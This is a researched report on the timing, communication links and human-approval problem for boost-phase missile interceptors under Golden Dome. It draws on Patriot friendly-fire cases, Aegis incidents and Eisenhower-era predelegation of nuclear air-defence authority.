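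With the laser, an officer would have had much longer to decide than with any interceptor. If the beam needs 20 seconds and the Hwasong-18 must stop thrusting by 165 seconds after launch, the crew can wait until 145 seconds to fire. That is 100 seconds after the first firing solution, or 80 seconds if the defence also protects Alaska. For the Hwasong-15, the equivalent figures are 200 and 175 seconds. The crew would lose nothing by waiting for part of this time, because a Hwasong-18 takes roughly a minute and a half to climb to 60 kilometres and the laser could not usefully fire before then.

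A salvo would quickly use up the time, since one aircraft can heat only one missile at a time. Between about 90 and 165 seconds after launch, a single laser that needed 20 seconds per missile could destroy three Hwasong-18s, even if it switched targets instantly. At 5 seconds each it could destroy 15, but only if it started at once and never missed. If several missiles were launched together, an officer would have almost none of the 100 seconds of decision time left.

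In February 2010, off the coast of California, the aircraft destroyed a short-range liquid-propellant missile while its engine was still burning. Low-power lasers tracked the target and measured atmospheric distortion, and then the main beam heated the missile until it broke up, less than two minutes after launch. Within an hour the crew fired at a solid-propellant missile, but the beam shut off before destroying it. Two more attempts that year failed.

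By then the programme had lost its main supporter. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had cancelled a planned second aircraft in 2009 and told Congress that the laser would need to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to work from a useful distance. As it stood, he said, the aircraft would have to circle inside Iran to hit an Iranian missile. A working fleet would need 10 to 20 aircraft, each costing $1.5 billion plus $100 million a year to operate. Gates's assessment was much more pessimistic than the 2003 figures, probably because those figures assumed the laser would reach its planned power and focus. The Pentagon ended the programme in 2011, after spending about $5 billion.

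No laser built since has come close to the required power. The US Army sent lasers of 10 to 50 kilowatts to the Middle East in 2024 for short-range air defence, with disappointing results, and hopes to develop others of up to 300 kilowatts. The Navy has put a 60-kilowatt laser on some destroyers. The laser in the 2003 study was ten times as powerful as the largest the Army hopes to develop and 50 times as powerful as the Navy's. The Missile Defense Agency later worked on a laser for the boost phase. Hudson Institute's *Drones Can Protect Us From Kim's Missiles*, an opinion article, said it would not be ready before 2023, and the agency has since backed away from laser weapons. The American Physical Society finds widespread agreement that no laser on an aircraft, drone or satellite will be able to disable a boosting ICBM within the 15-year period it considered.

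### Drones near North Korea

A rocket interceptor can also save time by starting close to the launch site, if something can keep it there. Garwin and Postol (2017), in *Airborne Patrol to Destroy DPRK ICBMs in Powered Flight*, proposed using the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone the United States had flown for years. A long-winged version could circle for about 37 hours 500 miles from its base in South Korea or Japan. It would carry two interceptors, each weighing 500 to 660 kilograms and able to reach 4 kilometres a second in 25 seconds.

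The drones would stay near North Korea, so the scheme has no absentee ratio. Garwin and Postol designed it to handle five missiles launched together. Three drones on station would carry enough interceptors to fire one at each missile, with one left over. They thought the United States could deploy the scheme by 2020. Goodby and Postol (2018) described patrols over the Sea of Japan or the Yellow Sea, well outside North Korean airspace.

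In their timeline, the interceptor launches 50 seconds after the missile. If it hits the missile's first stage at 150 seconds, it has flown about 285 kilometres in 100 seconds. If it waits for the second stage and hits at 190 seconds, it covers about 390 kilometres. The design relies on satellites detecting the engine within a few tenths of a second of ignition and on pairs of drones tracking the missile from two angles.

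Advocates of the idea have presented those 50 seconds as time for people to think. Hudson Institute's *There's a Way to Stop a North Korean Missile Attack* says that operators would have "nearly a minute" after detection to decide whether a launch was genuine and to fire, which it calls more than enough to prevent a mistake. But that is roughly the entire interval before the interceptor leaves, and the sensors and computers need some of it too. If cloud hides a liquid-propellant missile for the 45 seconds that the American Physical Society allows, the operators have 5 seconds left. The society also allows another 20 seconds for a firing solution, which would leave them no time to decide.

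The society examined drone basing using flight paths that Wells and colleagues computed for interceptors with speeds of 4 and 5 kilometres a second, fired from a height of 15 kilometres. For each missile, it took the circle from which an interceptor could reach it in time, then removed the parts over China, Russia or North Korea and a strip of sea, 100 or 200 kilometres wide, within reach of North Korean air defences.

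| Missile and target | Where a 5 km/s interceptor could wait safely with automatic fire | Effect of 30 s to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 to Boston | A strip of the Sea of Japan if air defences reach 100 km, a very small area if they reach 200 km | Radius shrinks by about 120 km |
| Hwasong-15 to Los Angeles | Usable areas of the Sea of Japan, even for a 4 km/s interceptor | Some decision time possible if Alaska goes undefended |
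| Hwasong-18 to Boston | Nowhere | Still nowhere |
| Hwasong-18 to Los Angeles | A very small area if air defences reach 100 km, otherwise nowhere | Radius shrinks by about 135 km, which removes that area |

The launch site in these calculations, close to the Chinese border, favours the attacker, but the attacker chooses it.

A 30-second pause shortens the reach of a 5-kilometre-a-second interceptor by a little less than the 150 kilometres it would cover at full speed, probably because gravity slows the interceptor as it climbs from the sea. The society does not give the exact number of seconds a human would have to decide at the Hwasong-15's safe positions. For Los Angeles, waiting until the 285-second deadline instead of 260 seconds would allow up to 25 more seconds, but the missile would be moving inland, away from the drones, during that time.

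A defender with space-based interceptors can make up for time spent deciding by launching more satellites. Adding drones over the same patch of sea would not help, because they would all be too far away. The only remedies are a faster interceptor, which may be too heavy for the drone, or patrols closer to the coast.

In remarks published by the Federation of American Scientists, Garwin wrote that "evident important errors" in the society's 2022 report accounted for its negative conclusions about the patrol. The society revised the report in February 2025 and now accepts that, under favourable assumptions, drones could protect the whole continental United States from the Hwasong-15. It has not changed its conclusion about the Hwasong-18, which North Korea first flew after Garwin and Postol made their proposal.

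The two sides also disagree about the interceptor. Garwin and Postol's kill vehicle can change its velocity by 1.5 or 2 kilometres a second, while the society wants at least 2.5. The society also objects to their 25-second booster because the interceptor then coasts for a long time. Garwin and Postol agreed in their 2018 paper for Congress, *Technical Refinements in Design Features of the Airborne Patrol*, that the interceptor's performance was central to whether the scheme would work.

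### Ships and fighter aircraft

Ships face the same geography with slower interceptors, because the launch tubes on the Navy's Aegis destroyers and cruisers limit an interceptor to about 4.5 kilometres a second. To protect the East Coast from a Hwasong-15, the ships would have to wait in a narrow band of the Sea of Japan and fire with no decision time. They could not protect the East Coast or the Midwest from a Hwasong-18. Keeping such expensive ships there permanently would draw the same criticism that the Navy already faces for missile defence patrols, so the society considers it more plausible to send them in a crisis.

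Fighters would have to get even closer, within 100 to 200 kilometres of the launch site and over North Korea itself, because their existing air-to-air missiles steer with fins and cannot work above about 30 kilometres. Flying there would be safe only after the United States had suppressed North Korean air defences, and by then it would already be at war. The Mitchell Institute (2021), a think tank linked to the Air Force's supporters, nevertheless argued for an air-launched interceptor and discussed an inventory of 300 to 500. It wanted the same weapon to provide a second chance to hit the warhead near the end of the warhead's flight.

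The United States has also tried to build a faster rocket for use from land or sea. According to the National Academies, the Missile Defense Agency started the Kinetic Energy Interceptor in 2002 as an alternative to the Airborne Laser, after the Defense Science Board recommended interceptors with higher speed and acceleration. Gates cancelled it in 2009. Williams and Dahlgren say the defence law Congress passed for the 2019 fiscal year required the agency to begin developing an air-launched or ship-based boost-phase interceptor. The Biden administration's 2022 review of missile defence did not mention boost-phase systems for defending the United States.

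Golden Dome has revived boost-phase interception, but not the schemes for launching interceptors from near North Korea. The Space Force's announced prototype agreements are all for interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society thinks the United States could develop and deploy suitable drones and interceptors within 15 years, though as of 2025 nobody had studied how many drones it would take. The drones and their interceptors could be designed not to threaten Russian or Chinese ICBMs, whereas a constellation covering North Korea's latitudes would inevitably threaten China's. But drones patrolling off one coast would leave most of the executive order's mission undone.

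## Communication links between commanders and orbiting interceptors

An officer can approve a shot from orbit only if the missile's track reaches the command post and the order then reaches the right satellite. Signals take about half a second at most to travel to orbit and back, and the American Physical Society allows 30 seconds for a decision. Distance alone therefore does not rule out an officer's approval, though some writers argue that it does. A better argument for letting satellites fire on their own is that the link may fail while a missile is in flight.

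### The path of one message

The nearest thing to a network for Golden Dome is the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture, which the Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the Space Force, is building in low orbit. Its tracking satellites carry infrared sensors, and its transport satellites relay data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a missile track will move through the network like this:

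1. A tracking satellite sees the missile, and a processor on board turns the images into a two-dimensional track, which gives the missile's position, its motion across the field of view and its brightness.
2. The satellite sends the track to the ground, directly or through other satellites.
3. A ground system run by the satellite's maker passes the track to a central system in one of two operations centres.
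4. The central system combines tracks from satellites that see the missile from different angles into a three-dimensional track for military users.

The return link to the interceptors is still only planned. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, wants an AI-powered command network to carry tracking data to the interceptors and to "rapidly present options to decision-makers", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. Software would pick an interceptor, and an officer would approve the shot. The order would go up through the relays to the carrier satellite, which would fire and report back.

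### How long the signal takes

Radio and laser signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Suppose North Korea launches a missile and the command post is in Colorado. A relay satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,800 kilometres above the central Pacific, has a line of sight to both places and is about 40,500 kilometres from each. Tracking data goes up to the satellite and down to the command post, and the order to fire goes up to the satellite and down to the interceptor. The signals therefore cover that distance about four times, which takes about 0.54 seconds.

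A chain of laser links in low orbit is faster. At a height of 1,000 kilometres, the arc from North Korea to Colorado is about 11,600 kilometres long. Allowing a third more distance for satellites that lie off the direct line, and 2,000 kilometres for the drop to the ground, gives 17,500 kilometres each way. The round trip takes 0.12 seconds.

Computers add further delay because they have to decrypt, route and combine messages. Transmission itself is fast: SDA's laser terminals send 2.5 gigabits a second, so a 10-kilobyte message leaves each satellite in about 30 microseconds. GAO says the processing must happen in "near real time" but gives no figure in seconds. Assuming the track and the order together pass through 20 machines that each take a tenth of a second, the total would be two seconds. The conclusion would hold even if the total were several times larger.

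| Step | Time | Reach lost by an interceptor flying at 4 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Signal travel by low-orbit laser chain | 0.12 s | 0.5 km |
| Signal travel by geostationary relay | 0.54 s | 2 km |
| Twenty machines at 0.1 s each (assumed) | 2 s | 8 km |
| Human decision, as the American Physical Society allows | 30 s | 120 km |

Two seconds of processing would raise the number of interceptors needed against a Hwasong-18 by about 4 per cent.

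The Space Review opinion article *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* claims that signal delay makes autonomy in space "an absolute physical necessity". Its example is a warning satellite in geostationary orbit that has seconds to dodge an attacker. The satellite's signal reaches the ground in about an eighth of a second, and nearly all the remaining delay comes from people, who have to notice the threat, analyse it and get approval. *When the speed of light closes the loop*, a blog post by dyb, makes the same case by comparing a 474-millisecond round trip through geostationary orbit with the 5 to 15 seconds available to stop a hypersonic glide weapon. The signal takes less than a tenth of even the shortest window.

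Signal delay rules out steering the kill vehicle from the ground, because the vehicle has to respond within a tenth of a second in the last moments. A half-second delay matters very little when an officer approves the shot, a minute or more earlier.

### The state of the relay network

Each transport satellite in SDA's first operational generation, Tranche 1, has four laser terminals, according to Space Daily's *In July 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026). Two point along the satellite's own orbit and two at neighbouring orbits. Satellites in the same orbit follow one another, so they may need to connect only once. Satellites in different orbits keep moving out of each other's line of sight and have to link to new satellites quickly.

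The Space Development Agency (SDA) meant to prove its laser communications with a demonstration generation of satellites, Tranche 0. GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025) lists eight laser capabilities that the four contractors had planned to show. By December 2024, one contractor had shown three of them, another had shown one, and the other two had shown none. No contractor had sent data between satellites in different orbits. The first contractor to link two satellites took about 11 months. SDA had by then awarded contracts worth almost $10 billion for the next two generations.

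Laser-link test results improved in 2025. In an interview reposted by ISS Tracker as *2025 was 'almost a watershed year' for the Space Development Agency*, SDA director Gurpartap Sandhoo says that Tranche 0 satellites linked by laser with each other, with the ground and, in August, with an aircraft in flight. Each of these was a single connection, and an order from Colorado to East Asia might need half a dozen or more in a row.

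Tranche 1 is to have 126 transport and 28 tracking satellites. SDA launched the first 42 transport satellites in autumn 2025, then stopped for months to fix faults. Some satellites had trouble with their electric thrusters and did not reach the right orbits, and Lockheed Martin lost contact with one, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long pause, tech issues* (2026). The agency also struggled to connect the satellites to its ground entry points and concluded that it would need more of these points. The agency's thermal models were also wrong, according to Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (2026).

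In March 2026 Sandhoo said that Tranche 1 had no laser mesh yet and was about three months behind, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026). He hoped to start building the mesh within six months. Space Daily reported that it was still switched off in mid-July. Checkouts of the satellites launched that month went much faster, according to Jewett's August report, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (2026). An October launch brought the total in orbit to 84. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* gives 2027 as the start of initial service but does not mention a working mesh.

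That service will be regional, starting with the Indo-Pacific. GAO reports that full capability needs Tranche 3, which SDA plans to start launching in 2029, a year after the Space Force hopes to demonstrate an interceptor. The Space Force planned to halt 2026 funding for Tranche 3's transport satellites while it looked at other options, according to Defense Daily's *As Space Force Plans Zeroing of Fiscal 2026 Funds for Tranche 3*. In December 2025, General Guetlein said his programme needed more capacity to move data through space (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge*).

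A large laser network may still be feasible. SpaceX told GAO that its Starlink constellation, then about 5,000 satellites, already sends data by laser, though the company called the links very challenging to establish and maintain. Military terminals send data far more slowly than the fastest commercial ones, partly because of encryption rules, but an order to fire contains very little data.

### How the link can fail

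Without working links between satellites, an interceptor can receive commands only while it is in sight of a ground station. A low-orbit satellite stays in view of a given station for about 10 minutes, according to GAO. A satellite 400 kilometres up drops below the horizon about 2,200 kilometres from the station. The Chinese silo field near Hami is about 4,000 kilometres from Tokyo, so a station in Japan could not reach an interceptor above the field.

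An enemy can also attack the link. Laser beams are hard to jam or intercept because they are about 1,000 times narrower than radio beams, but cloud can block them. The link to the ground may then have to use radio, which an enemy can jam. Every track that SDA's network combines will pass through one of two operations centres, which makes the centres obvious targets for hackers. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can temporarily black out radio links and fill low orbit with radiation. The American Starfish Prime test of 1962, about 400 kilometres up, disabled several satellites in the following months.

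The network's main protection is the number of routes through it. Sandhoo says SDA chose many small satellites because it expects to "take hits" and carry on. If a message has to cross eight links and each works 99 per cent of the time, all eight work at once only 92 per cent of the time. A second, separate route raises the chance that at least one route works to above 99 per cent, provided the two fail independently. They don't if both end at the same ground station or if an attacker jams both in the minute of launch.

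Satellites need software that lets them operate alone, which is hard to write. GAO reports that Raytheon pulled out of building seven tracking satellites after underestimating this kind of work, including what a satellite should do when it loses its network connection. Those satellites only had to keep tracking, while an interceptor satellite's software would also have to determine whether it was authorized to fire.

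### Hold fire, or fire on the last orders

If satellites hold their fire when they lose contact with commanders, none will shoot without permission, but an attacker can get past the defence cheaply by interrupting the link, even briefly. If the link fails for 30 seconds just as the defence gets its firing solution on a Hwasong-18, the interceptor loses as much reach as it would if an officer took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. An attacker could cause that loss with a jammer, without building a new missile.

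If a satellite can still fire on its last orders after losing its link, jamming helps the attacker much less. But any outage, including one caused by a software fault, then leaves armed satellites passing over other countries' launch sites with nobody able to stop them. The orders can also go out of date, because a president who authorises fire during a crisis can't withdraw permission from a satellite that has lost contact. A human on the loop offers no protection during an outage, when the system becomes fully automatic. Advance authority that lapses unless a commander renews it would limit the danger to a fixed period.

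Interceptors that fire without links to other satellites are also less effective. A three-dimensional track needs views from at least two satellites, so an isolated interceptor has only a poorer track from its own sensor. It also has no information about which missiles its neighbours are targeting. If ten isolated interceptors each chose at random among ten missiles in range, they would on average leave three or four missiles untargeted. A rule agreed in advance, such as targeting the nearest missile, would reduce this duplication but not eliminate it.

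### Updating an interceptor in flight

The link also matters after firing, because the missile may turn. In-flight target updates are messages that give the interceptor the new meeting point. If the updates stop 60 seconds before the planned impact and the missile immediately begins a sideways turn at 1 g, it will be almost 18 kilometres from the predicted point at the planned time of impact.

An interceptor could lose its last minute of updates and still hit a boosting missile, because the missile's flame is bright enough for the kill vehicle to find by itself. If the kill vehicle sees the flame from 300 kilometres away and closes at 10 kilometres a second, it has 30 seconds to correct its course. Correcting an 18-kilometre error in that time takes roughly 0.6 kilometres a second of sideways speed, about a quarter of the 2.5 kilometres a second that the American Physical Society's design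 can supply. The correction would use some fuel, and a sharper turn by the missile or an earlier break in the link could put the missile out of reach.

Defenders have less time against gliding hypersonic weapons. In Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official who argues for fully autonomous command, says an interceptor has less than about seven seconds between its last update and when it must find the glider itself.

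SpaceNews, reporting on an earlier GAO assessment, wrote that Tranche 1 tracking data might at first have to go to the ground for processing and then back to space, because vendors interpreted the laser standard differently. The extra distance would add a fraction of a second. The greater drawback is that every tracking update would depend on contact with the ground.

### Calling off a shot

On receiving an abort command, the kill vehicle steers away from the missile and takes about 1.2 seconds to shift 100 metres. The command takes up to 0.27 seconds to arrive through a geostationary relay, and if ten machines handle it along the way, each taking a tenth of a second, they add another second. The command post therefore has to send the abort at least 2.5 seconds before impact.

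The officer needs longer, because information about the missile also takes about a second to reach the ground, and a person needs perhaps ten seconds to understand it and act. Anything that happens in the last 14 seconds before impact comes too late for the officer to change the outcome. If an interceptor is fired 45 seconds after a Hwasong-18 launches and hits it at 165 seconds, the officer can still act on anything that happens in about the first 105 seconds after firing. In this case, the smallest adequate constellation allows no time for a decision before firing.

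Each abort uses up an interceptor, however, so a second missile launched within the next 200 seconds or so would face fewer interceptors. An enemy who could forge the abort command could disable the defence, so the system has to encrypt and verify every abort message. Encryption devices and laser terminals are already SDA's two worst supply bottlenecks, according to ISS Tracker's *Portions of the Pentagon's LEO constellation on hold as acquisition reviews proceed*.

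Designers also have to decide what the kill vehicle does if it receives no signal after it is fired. If it continues unless told to stop, a broken link prevents officers from calling off a doubtful shot. If it turns away unless an officer confirms the shot in flight, a person has to approve every hit, but jamming the link can save the missile. Under either rule, the launching government may see an American weapon fired at its rocket, even if an officer calls the weapon off in time.

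## Forms of pre-delegated fire authority

When the communication links work, human approval is the slowest part of an engagement. A government can shorten or remove that step by giving permission to fire before any missile is launched. The options range from requiring a person to approve every shot to letting software fire on its own.

### From approving each shot to full automation

The last column of the table counts the seconds between the firing solution and the launch of the interceptor.

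| Arrangement | Who decides | When | What they know | Seconds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | An officer on watch, or a superior whom the officer calls | 45 to 65 s after the missile's launch, or later | A short track, a rough heading and the political situation that day | About 12 at the very least, 30 in the American Physical Society's designs |
| Automatic fire with a human veto | Software, unless a supervisor objects | At the firing solution, with the veto shortly before or after firing | The same as above | None if the veto comes in flight, otherwise the length of the pause |
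| Standing permission limited by region, time or alert level | The president, or a commander acting for the president | Hours to years before the launch | Intelligence about a country and its missiles, but nothing about this launch | None if software holds the permission, 12 to 30 if an officer does |
| Full automation at all times | The officials who write and accept the firing rules | Before the satellites enter service | Test results and a forecast of the missiles they will face | None |

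The 12 seconds for approval include ten for an officer to understand the alert and act, and two for signals and processing. By the reach formula, even that delay would raise the number of interceptors needed against a solid-propellant Hwasong-18 by about 30 per cent. The 12-second figure assumes that the officer on watch has the authority to give approval. If the officer has to phone a superior, the call alone could take 30 seconds. Delegating authority to the officer removes the call, and delegating it to software also removes the 12 seconds.

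A veto can work in two ways. The software can announce its target, wait ten seconds and fire if nobody objects, which reduces the interceptor's reach as much as a ten-second wait for approval. Or it can fire at once and leave the supervisor to call off the kill vehicle in flight, which does not reduce reach but wastes an interceptor on every false alarm.

Standing permission to fire can be narrow. A president might allow automatic fire only at large rockets rising from North Korea, only for the next 48 hours, or only while American forces are on raised alert. Software can easily apply a geographic limit because the first sighting already shows roughly where the rocket came from. A time limit keeps a forgotten order from staying in force. An alert-level limit allows automatic fire only if someone raises the alert before the missile launches.

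Lisa Porter argued for full automation at a Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance event in August 2025. She said a large attack by Russia or China would leave too little time for a human in or on the loop. She expects jammed links and false data, so the weapons would have to divide the targets among themselves, without a command centre that could see the whole battle. She contrasted this with defence against smaller states, where a crew might have 20 minutes for each missile. Her argument is much weaker for a small attack with slow-burning missiles, which can leave time for approval.

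Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that little can change the conditions for meaningful oversight once a weapon is in service. The physics of orbital interceptors supports this view, because the size of the constellation limits how long anyone can wait before firing.

### Approval in the ground-based midcourse system

The existing American defence against ICBMs keeps people in the loop. The U.S. Army's manual for the system, *ATP 3-27.3* (2019), states that U.S. Northern Command directs engagements when a missile threatens the United States. The command's staff use the fire-control computers as a decision aid, and Army crews use them to issue the fire orders. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Stutz, who commanded the battalion in Alaska, told Breaking Defense (2022) that each crew has a director and a deputy who analyse the situation,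 make decisions and communicate with the "weapons release authority", the person who can permit a launch. The crews in Alaska and Colorado can each take over if the other cannot operate.

Soldiers supplied "the necessary human-in-the-loop" when the Missile Defense Agency launched an interceptor in a September 2021 test, according to *100th Missile Defense Brigade assists with MDA flight test* (Sheely, 2021). People approve the launch, but not the object that the interceptor hits. According to the Army's manual, the kill vehicle receives its last update from the ground, then uses its own sensors to distinguish the warhead from decoys and steers into the object it has selected.

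The crews used to answer to Strategic Command day to day and pass to Northern Command for combat. Since 1 October 2023 they have belonged to Northern Command, which removes a handover (U.S. Northern Command, 2023). The chain of command for interceptors in orbit is less clear. Riki Ellison, chairman of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, said in August 2025 that he thought officials were still working out who would be responsible for them. He expected Northern Command to have them at first, with Space Command perhaps taking a larger part later. Pflughoeft reports in Aerospace America that Northern Command, Space Command and Strategic Command all sit on an executive council that works with General Guetlein. If two of them had to agree on a shot, they would also have to confer within the 30 seconds.

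Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told a symposium that AI could move people from in the loop to on the loop for fire control and cut the number needed from a dozen to two (Defense One, *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day*, 2025). The Pentagon's slides for the Golden Dome industry day listed an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would do.

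### The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot

Weapons that have to react within seconds already fire by themselves while a person watches. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that at least 30 countries had such weapons to protect bases and vehicles from attacks too fast for a human response (CNAS 2015). American warships have carried two such systems, Phalanx and Aegis, for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to the ship, and Aegis is the radar and fire-control system on cruisers and destroyers. Officers on an Aegis ship can set rules beforehand for which kinds of target the system may engage by itself, and a supervisor can stop it.

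Patriot, the Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a missile defence that the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once officers authorized Safeguard to engage, its computers largely ran the battle. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks this suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, where anything coming in was probably hostile and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where its software is more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

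Boost-phase interceptors fall between these cases. They would face the same deadlines as Safeguard but might have to fire on an ordinary day, before anyone knew a war had begun.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because operators could not keep up with the steps of a ballistic-missile engagement. According to Hawley, the Army left the war overconfident in the system, then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews.

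### The Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base and killed both men on board. Its computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what British investigators concluded:

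- The battery's criteria for recognising such missiles covered every type in the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them.
- The jet's automatic identification signal had failed, probably without the crew knowing.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider air picture.
- The crew had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

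The investigators added that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A delay would therefore probably have helped even if the crew had not used it to deliberate. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures and had not been negligent.

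After that, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which allowed a second check before firing. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. The missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed its pilot.

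Several people could have prevented this. U.S. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and attributes it to hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had taught them.

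The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable. But it found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and poorly suited to a war with nine such missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights. The board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but still recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

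*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all friendly flights in the same war, the rate was about one in 20,000. The 18 per cent figure is closer to what an officer needs to know when the system recommends a shot, but it rests on only 11 cases, so it's a poor guide to any other weapon.

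Hawley's explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but operators heard little of this and trained mostly with set drills. The Army conceded, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at tracking aircraft. The Army later changed its training, but the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found the training inadequate for complex engagements in three successive user tests, the last reported in 2013.

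After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic-missile engagements often leave too little time to get permission, and in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire, so the order was never tested in that war.

### Eisenhower's advance authority over nuclear air defence

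Pre-delegated fire authority has covered weapons more destructive than an interceptor with no warhead. In the 1950s the United States planned to stop Soviet bombers with nuclear-armed rockets and missiles. National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) collects declassified records on how crews would have received permission to use them.

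In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told President Dwight Eisenhower that there would be too little time to ask his permission after radars had detected the bombers. It wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". On 18 April 1956 Eisenhower signed an authorization that let officers fire nuclear air-defence weapons in certain emergencies without further approval. By 1961 these weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to the historian Christopher Bright.

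The authority spread to other nuclear weapons, with conditions. Eisenhower issued guidelines in May 1957, and according to Burr, an analyst at the archive, they became the basis for detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959. These instructions let top commanders respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States and they could not reach the president. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a draft that ruled out use against minor attacks, limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president. *Presidential Authorization for the Expenditure of U.S. Atomic Weapons*, which officials drew up in October 1959, covered only the air defence of the United Kingdom and the American forces there.

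A president could attach the same kinds of conditions to interceptors in orbit, but some would be hard to apply because nobody can tell 45 seconds into a flight whether one rocket is a minor attack or the first of a hundred.

Eisenhower's permission stayed secret for less than a year and a half. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told a magazine that he could fire without wiring Washington. He added that his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". His staff kept using the interview to brief journalists, and in October 1958 a New York Times article based on it caused a stir.

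During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the rules for air defence did not match the weapons available. The plan for Florida allowed only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, the head of North American air defence, reminded the Joint Chiefs of Staff that most of his Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads, and asked whether his advance authority to use nuclear weapons still held. They replied that defences around Florida must stay non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. A general in their war room then had to ask whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. He was mostly right, though 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so it could follow the order.

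Under this system, officers still made the final decision, and they would have had much longer to make it against bombers than an ICBM's boost phase allows. If the Pentagon had bought only enough satellites for automatic fire, ordering the orbiting interceptors to wait for approval could create a similar mismatch, because the delay would require more satellites.

### Whether ten or thirty seconds is enough for judgement

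The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, twice what the American Physical Society allows, and they followed the computer. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He doubts that training fully solves the problem, because people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Army researchers to look into the 2003 shootings, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor of orbiting interceptors might wait years for an engagement.

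More time and a trained crew do not guarantee a better result. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea for a threat and shot it down. Its two crew ejected and survived. A missile passed within about 30 metres of a second jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), which also mentions several systemic failings listed in the Navy's summary. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, commanders saw what was happening too late to use it, which shows that a veto in flight depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time.

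These cases are all failures. Investigators rarely study correct decisions to hold fire in as much detail, so the cases show how rushed supervisors make mistakes but not how often. They also provide no comparison between people given ten seconds and people given thirty.

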